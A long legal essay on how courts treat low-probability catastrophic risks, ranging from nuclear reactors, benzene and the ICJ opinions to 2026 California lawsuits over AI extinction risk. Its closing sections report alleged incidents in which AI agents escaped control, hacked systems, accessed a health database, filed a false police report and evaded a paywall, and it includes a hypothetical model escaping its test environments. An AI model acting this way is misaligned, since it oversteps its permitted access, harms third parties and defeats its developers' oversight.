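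The Münster judges had also feared that a plutonium industry would endanger civil liberties. The Constitutional Court replied that no one could yet know whether this would happen, and that judges have no legal criteria for predicting it. Parliament and the government had to decide and take political responsibility. They also had to watch for signs of danger, and parliament would have to act if any appeared.

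Politicians eventually stopped the reactor. Marth (1992), in *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*, a history of the project, says that its builders finished it in 1985 but never got permission to operate it, and that the project ended in March 1991. After Fukushima, parliament voted to close every German reactor. Kersten (2012), in *A Farewell to Residual Risk*, notes that the commission advising the government thought people's perception of the risks had changed but the risks themselves had not. Kersten considers this reassessment constitutionally acceptable. Under Kalkar, the level of risk that citizens must bear is partly a political choice, which parliament can revise without new scientific findings.

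### Benzene and "significant risk"

In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. Benzene causes leukemia at high concentrations, but OSHA had little evidence about what it does at ten parts per million. It relied on a general policy that no level of a cancer-causing substance is safe unless someone proves otherwise, and that the limit should therefore be as low as industry can manage. OSHA estimated that the new limit would require about $266 million in equipment and reduce the exposure of 35,000 workers.

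The Supreme Court struck down the benzene limit in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*. Stevens (1980) wrote the lead opinion for four of the nine justices, and a fifth agreed with the result for other reasons. *Safety Law—Occupational Safety and Health—The Benzene Case*, a law review note, quotes Stevens as saying at oral argument, "If you win this case, somebody may die as a result."

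The lead opinion holds that OSHA must first show that a "significant risk" more likely than not exists at the existing limit. The probability of harm itself can be far below 50%. Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well see a significant risk if regularly inhaling gasoline vapors had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal.

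The examples leave a million-fold gap, but one is about a single drink and the other about regular exposure. Someone who drinks five glasses of water a day for 70 years has about 128,000 drinks. At a risk of one in a billion per drink, the lifetime risk is about one in 8,000, which is only eight times smaller than the risk in the other example.

OSHA might have won if it had relied on an estimate it rejected. An industry witness had testified that current exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that comes to 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000. Stevens acknowledged that OSHA might have considered preventing these deaths significant, but found that it had never said so. OSHA had instead said that it had to choose the most protective limit because precise estimates were impossible. It issued the same limit again in 1987, this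 time with estimates of the leukemia deaths it would prevent.

The opinion gives regulators considerable leeway when the science is uncertain. They don't have to calculate an exact probability, and they can make cautious assumptions as long as "a body of reputable scientific thought" supports them. But they can't treat a lack of proof of safety as proof of significant danger.

Stevens stated both odds as risks to one person, which works badly for extinction. If a technology has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people, each person's risk is the same as in the chlorinated-water example. The test gives no extra weight to the fact that everyone would die together, while the German sliding scale does.

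### Deference to a prediction of zero

The National Environmental Policy Act requires the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to study a reactor's environmental effects before licensing it. In the 1970s the NRC adopted a table of standard figures for the effects of producing fuel and disposing of waste. The figure for leaks from permanently buried waste was zero, and boards licensing individual plants had to use it.

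The NRC acknowledged that its assumption of zero radioactive releases from buried waste was uncertain. It planned to seal the waste in a salt repository several hundred meters underground, but a geological fault, a meteor strike or human intrusion might let water in. An appeals court ruled that the NRC could not prevent these uncertainties from affecting individual licensing decisions. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0.

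In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, O'Connor (1983) treats zero release as a working assumption and gives three reasons for accepting it. The NRC was using it for a limited purpose and had separate programs for choosing a disposal method and site. It had offset any optimism by assuming elsewhere in the table that all the radioactive gases in the fuel would escape before the repository closed. And it was making a prediction "at the frontiers of science", where a court should generally be "at its most deferential".

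The second reason is the weakest, because overestimating the gases that escape in the first 20 years does not help the people exposed to waste that leaks after 5,000 years. The environmental group that sued did not dispute that the NRC's prediction was probably right, which made the case easier for the Court. But the federal government still hasn't built a permanent repository for waste from commercial reactors, so the prediction remains untested.

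The same deference would have protected the NRC if it had predicted serious leaks and refused licenses. Courts defer as much to a regulator that dismisses a small risk as to one that takes it seriously, provided that the regulator explains its reasons and admits what it doesn't know.

### Whether to study terrorist attacks on reactors

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC considered a plan to store more used fuel at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. A local group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, wanted the environmental review to cover a terrorist attack. The NRC refused, and Judge Sidney Thomas of the Ninth Circuit summarized its view that an attack was too "remote and speculative" to consider at all.

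The NRC lost in 2006. ELR's *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006), a summary in a legal reporter, describes its mistake as "categorically refusing" to consider an attack. According to JURIST's *Appeals court rules nuclear plant expansion must be weighed for terror risk* (2006), the judges were troubled that the NRC called the threat speculative while planning a "top to bottom" review of security against it. The NRC had also argued that nobody could calculate the probability of an attack, but the court replied that an agency can assess a risk in words when it lacks a number.

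The Third Circuit disagreed in 2009. Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) explains that New Jersey wanted the NRC to study an attack from the air before relicensing the Oyster Creek plant for 20 more years. The court held that there was no "reasonably close causal relationship" between the license and an attack, because terrorists would be responsible for the attack and the NRC does not control airspace. It added that the NRC had already studied severe accidents and concluded that an attack would do no worse damage than such an accident.

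The Ninth Circuit had the better argument about probability, because an agency that pays for guards against a threat can't reasonably treat the chance of it as zero. The causal argument is harder to assess, because terrorists choose to attack but a license keeps their target in operation for another 20 years. The answer could matter for AI too, since many of the feared disasters involve someone misusing a model, and an environmental review can ignore most of those disasters if a criminal's choice breaks the causal link.

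German judges went further than either American court. Winter reports that in 2008 Germany's highest administrative court ruled, in a case about fuel storage at the Brunsbüttel plant, that terrorist attacks are not part of the residual risk. The authorities must therefore require precautions against them, whereas the Ninth Circuit required only a study.

That study had little practical effect. The NRC wrote a supplement, found no significant impact and let the storage go ahead. Mothers for Peace sued again, and the same three judges denied its petition in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Thomas, 2011).

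### The environmental rule on unlikely catastrophes

For almost 40 years, US environmental review had an explicit rule on low-probability catastrophes. The White House Council on Environmental Quality included it in its regulations for all federal agencies.

Under its first version, from 1978, an agency that could not find out how harmful a project might be had to describe the worst case and say how likely it was. In 1983 a federal appeals court applied this rule to an oil terminal project at Galveston, Texas, and required an analysis of a supertanker losing its entire cargo in the bay. Agencies complained that they could always imagine a worse case.

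In 1986 the council replaced the rule with one that required agencies to consider "reasonably foreseeable" effects, including those with "catastrophic consequences, even if their probability of occurrence is low". The analysis needed support from credible scientific evidence, could not rest on pure conjecture, and had to be "within the rule of reason", meaning in proportion to its usefulness. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a ski resort, the Supreme Court accepted the change and held that the Act itself does not require a worst-case analysis.

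The 1986 rule screened out fanciful claims by the quality of their evidence, much as the German court did in the collider case. It set no minimum probability. A one-in-a-million chance of a dam collapse would count if engineers could explain how it might happen, but a supposed one-in-ten chance based on a dream would not.

The council kept the rule when it revised its regulations in 2020 and 2024. In November 2024, however, a federal appeals court said that the council had never had the power to issue binding regulations, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1977 executive order on which the council had relied. The council then rescinded all of its regulations, including this one, effective April 11, 2025.

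Seven weeks later the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, about an 88-mile railroad that would carry oil out of a remote part of Utah. A lower court had faulted the regulator for not studying the effects of the extra drilling and refining. The Supreme Court reversed, again without dissent. It held that agencies need not study the effects of separate projects, and that judges should defer to agencies' choices about what to study and in how much detail, as long as those choices fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". A flawed study is grounds for blocking a project only if the agency might have decided differently with a better one.

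A court hearing a new case would start with the Act, which since 2023 has required agencies to study "reasonably foreseeable environmental effects" but does not mention catastrophes. Courts have generally called an effect reasonably foreseeable if it is likely enough that a person of ordinary prudence would consider it. This test can cover unlikely disasters, since prudent people insure their homes against fire. The court would also look at the agency's own procedures and at earlier decisions under the Act. The most helpful decision for challengers is *New York v. NRC* (2012), in which the D.C. Circuit considered fires and leaks in stored nuclear fuel. It held that an agency can skip studying an event's consequences only if the event's probability is effectively zero.

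An agency that refused to consider a well-documented danger at all would therefore still be taking a legal risk. But a few pages of explanation would probably satisfy most judges, and opponents can no longer cite a regulation under which low-probability catastrophes count. *Seven County* also strengthens the Third Circuit's argument about terrorism, because it treats a separate project as a break in the chain of causes, and an agency could argue that a separate crime breaks the chain too. But the decision does not mention terrorism, so the Ninth Circuit's ruling still binds courts in the western states.

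### Antibiotics in animal feed

In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU courts worked out what precaution requires of a regulator. Farmers were adding small doses of the antibiotic virginiamycin, which only Pfizer made, to feed to make animals grow faster. The EU's governments feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass this resistance to bacteria that infect people, which could make related drugs useless in hospitals. In December 1998 they banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics as growth promoters.

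Pfizer argued that nobody had shown this happening. The EU's own scientific committee had also advised that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had first raised the alarm.

The court upheld the ban. It held that regulators can act without conclusive proof of how real or serious a risk is, as long as the data available at the time adequately support the concern. A "purely hypothetical" risk, based on conjecture, is not enough, so a regulator can't justify a ban by pointing out that zero risk is impossible to prove.

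The regulator must also obtain a scientific assessment that is as thorough as circumstances allow, and decide what level of risk is unacceptable. It can reject its experts' conclusion if it gives reasons backed by evidence of at least equal scientific quality. Judges look only for obvious errors, so the court didn't have to decide which scientists were right. The court had no estimate of the probability of harm and did not ask for one.

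*Pfizer* is a weaker precedent for regulating speculative risks than it may seem. Doctors already knew that bacteria could become resistant to antibiotics and pass that resistance to other kinds of bacteria. The parties disputed whether this would happen on a harmful scale with one drug. With human extinction, the mechanism itself is usually in dispute.

### What a regulator would need for a risk with no track record

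Suppose Congress gave an agency the power to limit "significant risks" from AI, and the agency banned a type of model because it might cause human extinction. To show that the risk was significant, the agency could start with forecasts. Even the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, which is well above Stevens's one in a thousand.

The forecasts alone would probably not be enough. OSHA had data on workers who had died after high exposures to benzene, and had to extrapolate down to lower ones. An AI regulator would have to extrapolate up, from incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face to a disaster that has never happened, and it would have no equivalent of the curve that relates benzene dose to leukemia cases. Even if the agency had good evidence for the early steps toward such a disaster, the company would reply that the last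 ones are conjecture. An EU regulator defending a similar ban under *Pfizer* would face much the same argument.

In that situation, it is legally safer for a regulator to demand information. Huber describes a category in German law called "suspected danger", in which there are signs of a threat but officials know too little to predict whether it will happen. They can usually investigate, but not yet act against the threat itself. Investigating and acting are sometimes hard to separate. In one case, officials suspected that a farmer had fed hormones to a herd of calves, and the only way to find out was to slaughter them. The calves had been fed lawfully, but the court still accepted the slaughter as an investigation. Testing an AI model is much less destructive, so a court should find it easier to approve.

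Judges would also defer less to a US agency's reading of its own powers than they once did. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court overruled it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges now decide for themselves what a law means. If the AI agency read "significant" to include a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, a judge who disagreed would no longer have to accept that reading.

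Even after this change, courts still defer to agencies on scientific questions. Under *Seven County*, judges interpret the law themselves but defer when an agency uses discretion that the law has given it. Under *Baltimore Gas*, they should be especially deferential to predictions at the edge of scientific knowledge. A court could therefore accept the agency's judgment of how dangerous the models are but reject its reading of "significant". Congress could prevent this by stating a minimum probability, or by clearly leaving that choice to the agency.

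The burden of proof would matter at least as much. Stevens put it on OSHA because Congress had not said otherwise, and noted that in some laws on toxic substances Congress had made the other side prove safety. German nuclear law does this too. According to Winter, an operator doesn't get a license unless it supplies enough information to show that its reactor meets the safety requirements. When nobody knows how large a risk is, whoever has the burden of proof will usually lose. If a law made AI companies show that their models were safe before release, the agency wouldn't have to prove an unprecedented danger. But the law would also let the agency block a harmless model because nobody could prove that it was harmless, so Congress would have to say how much evidence of safety is enough.

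## Nuclear weapons and climate change before the International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations, has described two dangers as threats to humanity as a whole: nuclear weapons in 1996 and climate change in 2025. Both times, the UN General Assembly had asked for an advisory opinion, which explains the law but does not bind any country. The Court has never held that a threat to humanity's survival has legal consequences of its own. In 1996 it gave a distinct legal role to the survival of individual states but not to that of humanity, and in 2025 it relied on treaties and an older rule about environmental harm.

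| | Nuclear weapons (1996) | Climate change (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the danger | Deliberate use of a known weapon | Emissions from every country |
| Main law | Self-defense and the law of armed conflict | Climate treaties and the duty to prevent significant harm |
| Evidence of risk | The Court declined to quantify it | Reports of the UN's climate science panel |
| Answer | Use is generally unlawful, but undecided if a state's survival is at stake | Countries must meet a "stringent" standard of care |
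| Vote | 7–7 on the central question | Unanimous |

### What the Court decided about nuclear weapons

The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons "in any circumstance". In *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the Court wrote that these weapons have the "potential to destroy all civilization and the entire ecosystem of the planet", and noted the danger of radiation to future generations. It said it had to take both into account when applying the law.

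Like Congress in 2022, the Court used the word "potential" without saying how likely the outcome was. Some countries argued that a nuclear strike was so likely to escalate that it could never be a proportionate response to an attack. The Court found it unnecessary to quantify this risk and said only that governments should bear it in mind. It also declined to write "scenarios" of nuclear war.

Whether using nuclear weapons could be lawful depended partly on the risk of escalation. The United Kingdom had argued that a small nuclear weapon used against warships at sea might kill few civilians. But if the strike had a one in ten chance of starting a war that killed a billion people, the expected death toll would be 100 million. Without a view on escalation, the Court could not tell whether the British example was a limited attack or one that carried a serious risk of mass death.

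The judges found, by 11 votes to three, that no treaty or custom bans nuclear weapons completely. They agreed unanimously that any use must comply with the rules on self-defense and armed conflict, which forbid weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers. The Court considered the use of nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with these rules and concluded that it would "generally" be unlawful. It could not decide whether it would be unlawful in an "extreme circumstance of self-defence", when a state's survival is at stake.

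The Court stopped there partly because countries that defended limited nuclear strikes had not specified when such strikes would be lawful or shown that they would not escalate, so it felt unable to accept or reject their view. It also had to consider every state's right to survive and many countries' long reliance on nuclear deterrence.

### The survival of a state

The Court did not define "survival", but a state can cease to exist while its people live on. If a country's army were collapsing and a neighbor were about to annex it, the country's survival as a state would be at stake, although nearly all its inhabitants would live. The Court's 1996 opinion does not settle whether that country could lawfully use nuclear weapons, even if using them would kill far more people than the annexation.

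In its climate opinion, the Court considered islands threatened by rising seas and held that a state that loses one of the elements of statehood does not necessarily cease to exist. A state might therefore survive legally after its land is under water, though a state's survival is not a good substitute for the survival of the species.

President Mohammed Bedjaoui, whose casting vote broke the 7–7 tie, wrote that a state using nuclear weapons to save itself could endanger all of humanity, and that it would be "quite foolhardy" to put the state's survival first without hesitation. He nevertheless supported the Court's answer because two fundamental principles conflicted and existing law did not resolve the conflict. In his view, this gave no country permission to use the weapons.

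Judge Gilbert Guillaume drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that no legal system can take away its members' right to defend their own existence and that states remain free to act where the law is silent. A government under attack could therefore cite the same paragraph as permission, although Bedjaoui insisted that it gave none.

### How the judges split

In the tied vote on the central paragraph, the seven judges who voted against it disagreed about whether nuclear weapons could be lawful. Three of them, Mohamed Shahabuddeen, Christopher Weeramantry and Abdul Koroma, had also rejected the finding that no complete ban exists. Guillaume voted against the paragraph because it did not openly recognize deterrence as lawful. Shigeru Oda, who also voted against it, was the only judge who had voted against answering the General Assembly at all.

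Some judges who voted for the paragraph also believed that the law was stricter than its wording suggested. Géza Herczegh wrote that humanitarian law "categorically and unequivocally" prohibits using weapons of mass destruction, but voted for the paragraph because it contained other conclusions he supported. Because the Court put "generally unlawful" and "cannot decide" to a single vote, the count does not reliably show what the judges thought about either.

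Shahabuddeen described the real question as whether a state may defend itself to the point of endangering humanity's survival. In his view, the right of self-defense does not include a right to every weapon. He cited a war crimes tribunal at Nuremberg, which had held that armies must follow the rules even if doing so loses them the war. This argument answers Guillaume better than an appeal to the size of the danger, because it does not depend on how likely a strike is to escalate.

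### Weeramantry's argument from the end of humanity

Weeramantry, a Sri Lankan judge, wrote a long dissent arguing that any threat or use of nuclear weapons is unlawful. Much of the dissent relies on ordinary rules of war, such as those against unnecessary suffering and harm to neutral countries. But he also argued that the danger to the human species changes what the law can permit.

Weeramantry drew an analogy with environmental law, which was lax until people learned that the air and oceans could not absorb unlimited pollution. The laws of war likewise developed when humanity could expect to recover from even a very destructive conflict. He argued that the law had to adapt because nuclear weapons had created a "limit situation", in which humanity might not survive the next war.

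Weeramantry then cited the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who wrote that law is concerned with arrangements for continued existence, "not with those of a suicide club". A legal system presupposes the continued existence of a community, so a rule that lets one member destroy the whole community would undermine the system that contains it. Weeramantry also used a test from the philosopher John Rawls, asking whether a country would accept such a rule without knowing if it would have nuclear weapons.

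Weeramantry also held that no generation may inflict damage as lasting as that of nuclear weapons on the generations that follow. Plutonium-239, one of the products of a nuclear explosion, has a half-life of 24,100 years.

The argument from Hart works well against a rule that would allow a government to kill everyone deliberately, but it is much weaker against a rule that allows a small risk of that outcome. Communities accept some risk to their own existence whenever they fight a major war. Weeramantry connected the two cases by treating escalation as almost inevitable, citing former US officials such as Robert McNamara. His conclusion is hard to reject if McNamara was right, but if most limited strikes would stay limited, Weeramantry would need to explain how much risk makes a rule suicidal, which again raises the question of minimum probability.

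Hart's own theory also presents a difficulty. Hart was describing rules that a society needs in order to last. He did not claim that a rule stops being law because it is dangerous, and a community can adopt a suicidal rule by mistake.

### The "existential problem" of climate change

On July 23, 2025, the ICJ explained what international law requires countries to do about greenhouse gas emissions and what follows if they fail. Reading the opinion aloud, the Court's president, Yuji Iwasawa, called climate change "an existential problem of planetary proportions that imperils all forms of life" (IPS, *Climate Change An Existential Threat To Humanity, Urges Action*, 2025). The Court also recognized an "urgent and existential threat" (quoted in Dunne, Gabbatiss and Lempriere, *ICJ*, 2025).

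The full text, in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), sets out several duties:

- Members of the Paris Agreement must adopt climate plans that reflect their highest possible ambition and that, taken together, can achieve its goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C.
- They must make their best efforts to carry out those plans, and developed countries must help developing ones pay for climate action.
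- All countries, including those outside the climate treaties, must take due care to prevent significant harm to the climate and must cooperate with one another.
- A country that breaks these rules must stop. It may also owe compensation if there is a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between its conduct and the damage.

None of these duties depends on the problem being existential. The Court attached no legal test to the word "existential", and the sentence about planetary proportions comes after the legal analysis, just before the formal answer. Rising seas, extreme weather and damage to ecosystems were enough to meet the requirement of "significant" harm.

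The scale of the danger did affect the law. The Court required a "stringent" standard of care because the risk is urgent, affects every country and is "indisputably established". But a danger could meet all these conditions without threatening extinction, and the phrase "all forms of life" is not a finding that climate change will kill everyone.

The Court called climate change existential partly to explain the limits of its own role. In the passage quoted by A&O Shearman's *The ICJ and the climate crisis*, it wrote that the problem was "more than a legal problem" and that a lasting solution needs "human will and wisdom" to change how people live.

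### The duty to prevent significant harm

The duty to prevent significant harm to the environment is the most useful rule for other large risks. It began with a smelter in Canada whose fumes damaged land in the United States. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held that a state may not allow its territory to be used to cause such damage in another state, but only when the harm is serious and the evidence "clear and convincing".

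The Court's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons recognized a general obligation to respect the environment beyond a country's borders. This obligation did little to restrict nuclear weapons, because the Court held that environmental treaties do not take away the right of self-defense. The obligation has since become much broader. In its 2025 opinion on climate change, the Court relied on the 1996 passage to reject an argument that the obligation covers only direct cross-border harm, such as smoke drifting into a neighboring country.

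The duty now applies before anything has gone wrong, as long as there is a risk of significant harm. The Court considers probability and severity together, and requires more care as either increases. Suppose a dam near a border has a one in 1,000 chance of failing. Regular inspections might be enough if the water would flood only a few empty fields abroad, but if it would flood a city, the government would probably have to demand a safer design and consult its neighbor before construction began.

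This resembles the German courts' sliding scale for reactors and colliders. The ICJ gave no formula or minimum probability either, so its opinion does not establish how much care a one-in-a-million chance of extinction requires. It did say that a country fails in its duty if it ignores "plausible indications of potential risks". This standard excludes invented disasters but leaves much room to argue about which warnings are plausible.

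The rule requires a government to use the means reasonably available to it to prevent harm, and a government does not break it merely because harm occurs. A rich country must usually do more than a poor one. The means include regulating private companies, assessing dangerous projects and actively looking for scientific information. Governments may also have to notify and consult other countries.

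Two features of the duty would help with unprecedented risks. A country can be responsible for failing to take care even if no damage has followed, so it can be held responsible before a catastrophe happens. And because the duty to protect the climate is owed to all countries, a country that has suffered no harm can still demand that another stop its violation, though it cannot claim compensation for itself.

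### Whether the duty could cover a new technology

Neither opinion required the Court to decide whether a speculative mechanism of harm was real. Hiroshima had shown what a nuclear weapon does to a city, and the dispute was about when a government could deliberately use one. By 2025, climate change was already causing harm, and the scientific panel's reports explained how. Someone who warns that an AI system could cause human extinction still has to show how it would happen.

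The best argument for extending the prevention duty is that it was designed for cases where governments have a credible warning but not yet proof. The Court has applied old rules to new dangers before. In 1996 it held that humanitarian law covers weapons "of the future", and in 2025 it extended a rule first applied to factory fumes to the whole climate. When discussing how to prevent climate harm, it also said that countries should use "prudence and caution" with technologies that pose further risks.

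Suppose a government learns that a local company's AI model has escaped several test environments, and that the company's researchers think a more capable version could shut down power plants abroad. Under this argument, the government would have to investigate, make the company take precautions and perhaps warn the countries at risk, even if it did not believe AI could cause human extinction. If the researchers turned out to be wrong, the main harm would be some unnecessary testing and delay.

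The best argument against extending climate law's demanding standard to AI is that AI lacks the conditions that justified it. Governments had accepted the scientific panel's reports on climate as authoritative, and treaties gave the general duty much of its detail. There is no comparable scientific consensus about extinction from AI, and no country has adopted a treaty like MIRI's. A court would have to decide what counts as adequate care with little agreed practice to guide it.

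The duty also concerns harm to the environment. It might cover an engineered virus that spreads across borders, since the Court said in 1996 that the environment includes "the very health of human beings". A permanent AI dictatorship that did not harm the environment would be hard to bring under it. In 1949 the Court stated a broader rule, that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. But a state's knowledge is hard to establish when experts disagree about whether the danger exists.

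On balance, the prevention duty reasonably supports requiring governments to investigate a credible AI danger that could cross borders, especially one that could damage the environment or human health. It gives much less support to banning a technology because it might cause extinction. The General Assembly could ask the ICJ to clarify what the duty requires without the consent of the countries that host the leading AI companies. A lawsuit against one of those countries would be harder to bring, because the Court can decide a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China has accepted it for disputes in general.

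## AI extinction claims in court in 2026

The risk of AI causing human extinction came up in three California cases in 2026. Elon Musk's lawyers wanted an expert to explain the risk to a jury in a dispute about OpenAI's conversion into a business. A protester who had helped block OpenAI's doors planned to argue that the risk excused the offense. Four nonprofits cited the risk when they asked a judge to stop five companies from developing more capable AI. By early December, no court had ruled in these cases on how large the risk is.

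### Musk v. Altman

Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. He later sued his former partners, alleging that they had "looted" the charity by converting it into a for-profit company, which was worth $852 billion by the time of the trial. His lawyers planned to call Stuart Russell, a UC Berkeley computer scientist and leading AI expert, and OpenAI's lawyers wanted to limit his testimony. On April 30, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told both sides that Russell could not discuss extinction or catastrophe, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026).

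Musk's lawyer Steve Molo told the judge, "We all could die because of AI." He protested that these risks were scientifically accepted and that many experts worldwide took them seriously. He also thought it ironic to keep them from the jury when, he suggested, OpenAI presents itself as a company trying to prevent them.

Gonzalez Rogers replied that the legal claims concerned a charitable trust and that she would not let the trial get sidetracked. She did not want anyone to exploit the issue in her courtroom "for the world to see". She also suspected plenty of people would not want Musk in charge of humanity's future, but said the trial would not cover that either.

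Her main reason was therefore relevance. If a donor gives a charity money to build an asteroid shelter and the directors build a hotel instead, they have broken their promise whether or not an asteroid is coming. An astronomer's testimony about the odds would not help the jury.

A charity's purpose depends on what its founders believed and promised, not on whether they were right. Molo could argue that jurors need to know what the charity was meant to prevent before they can judge whether its directors betrayed it, but Musk had already testified that he had worried AI "could also kill everyone".

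The judge's view of the science is less clear. She said "There are risks, sure", and when Molo insisted that the danger was real, she answered, "I believe you may believe that." She also told him that Russell could testify "to the risks I've found credible", which implies that she had already approved some of Russell's opinions and not others. Federal judges have to screen expert testimony for reliability, so she may have found the extinction scenarios too speculative. But the reasons she gave in this exchange would have applied even if she considered those scenarios well founded.

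An AI company could cite the ruling to keep the topic of extinction out of a contract or trust case. The ruling would be much less useful in a case about safety, because Gonzalez Rogers said a federal court might one day hold a trial on whether AI had damaged humanity.

### Wynd Kaufmyn and the necessity defense

On February 22, 2025, members of the protest group Stop AI chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco offices and sat in front of it. Police told them they could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. They refused, and the police cited them and cut the chains. A jury later convicted one of them, 68-year-old Wynd Kaufmyn, of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After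 Chaining Doors* gives these facts and a sentencing date of June 22, 2026.

The defense had planned to argue necessity, meaning that Kaufmyn committed the offense to prevent a greater harm. Under California's standard jury instruction, a defendant has to prove six things, each as more likely than not:

1. They acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to themselves or someone else.
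2. They had no adequate legal alternative.
3. Their act did not create a greater danger than the one it avoided.
4. They actually believed the act was necessary to prevent the harm.
5. A reasonable person would have believed this too.
6. They did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

A judge gives this instruction only if the evidence would allow a jury to find all six. The defense can therefore fail because the judge does not give the instruction or because the jury rejects the defense. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins's announcement does not mention necessity, so it does not show which happened in Kaufmyn's case. Jenkins said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters can endanger public safety "as a means to an end", which is consistent with either outcome.

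Even if the jurors considered the defense, their verdict would not show that they thought AI was safe. A juror who thought extinction quite likely could still convict because Kaufmyn had legal alternatives, such as protesting on the sidewalk or lobbying for a law. The fourth and fifth elements are also hard to prove. Chaining an office door on a Saturday does very little to slow AI development, since models are trained in data centers, which keep running when the office is closed.

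California's emergency requirement is the hardest to meet for anyone worried about extinction, because state courts have described the threatened harm as immediate. Climate protesters have had the same difficulty in other countries. In 2018, activists dressed as tennis players occupied a Credit Suisse branch in Lausanne, Switzerland, to protest the bank's fossil fuel investments. A local judge acquitted them on grounds of necessity, but an appeals court convicted them, and in 2021 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court upheld the convictions for trespass. It held that a danger is imminent only if it is likely to materialize soon, at least within hours of the offense. The court did not doubt that climate change was serious, but held that it did not meet this standard.

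An AI protester would almost certainly fail that test too. The best argument for a looser test is that the last chance to prevent a disaster may come long before the disaster. If a company is about to finish a model that nobody will be able to shut down, stopping the work a month later might be useless, even if the model would take two years to do any damage. Under a looser test, a court could ask how soon the opportunity to act will disappear.

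That view of imminence is reasonable, but it would not have helped Kaufmyn much, because she would still have had to show that the opportunity was disappearing that weekend and that chaining the door would make a difference. It would also let people break the law because of a forecast. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a case about a protest at a tax office, the Ninth Circuit refused to allow necessity defenses for "indirect" civil disobedience, in which people break a law other than the one they are protesting. It reasoned that protesters can always try to persuade Congress instead. The decision does not bind California's courts, but a state judge could easily find the reasoning persuasive.

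A lawsuit is another legal alternative, so the suit that four nonprofits filed in November 2026 makes it harder for future protesters to claim that they had no legal alternative.

### The nonprofits' suit against five AI companies

The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court on November 12, in a case called *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic*. Their filing, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, begins with the July break-in at Hugging Face. The plaintiffs then allege that several of the companies went on to investigate dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of other cases in which their models attacked computers or escaped control without human involvement.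 They give four examples of what AI agents did:

- tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library;
- got into an Australian government healthcare database without permission;
- sent a false report to the Philadelphia police;
- got around a paywall to reach the State of Georgia's vote count data.

These four incidents vary a lot in seriousness. Getting around a paywall is a minor offense when a person does it, while unauthorized access to a health database is a serious breach of privacy. The plaintiffs do not allege that anyone died in any of them. Nobody told the agents to do these things, which supports the plaintiffs' claim that the companies do not reliably control their models.

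The plaintiffs describe AI models as "black boxes" that the companies do not fully understand and have no realistic plan to control. They warn of AI-driven cyberattacks and bioweapons, and allege that the companies themselves assign "intolerably high odds" to extreme devastation, including the death of everyone on Earth. They also say AI will soon begin to improve itself without human help and could become impossible to control.

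In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, a commentary on the 63-page complaint, Hetzscholdt (2026) finds the evidence of real safety failures persuasive but the claims about existential threats speculative. Hetzscholdt also objects that the plaintiffs tend to treat incomplete understanding as if it were a lack of control. Nobody can perfectly predict how a drug or an aircraft will behave, but regulators allow both because people can test and monitor them. The objection has merit, but an AI model may try to evade monitoring, which a drug does not do. The July break-in is therefore better evidence for the plaintiffs than the general point that nobody fully understands AI models.

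### The conduct that the plaintiffs call unlawful

California's Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. The word "unlawful" lets a plaintiff borrow other laws, so a company that breaks almost any law in the course of business also violates this one. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

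1. letting AI systems recursively improve themselves;
2. developing superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work;
3. deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
4. deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
5. deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The last two rest largely on past events. The plaintiffs could prove them with company reports and victims' testimony, without having to persuade a judge that AI might kill everyone. The first two depend much more on predictions, since few people would object to self-improving AI if they were sure it would stay under control. The third could rest on past events or predictions, depending on which risks the plaintiffs try to prove.

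No California law forbids developing AGI, so the plaintiffs need a law broad enough to cover it. They argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which in California means something that harms health or interferes with the use of property and affects a considerable number of people. According to Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, the plaintiffs accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with property such as computer systems.

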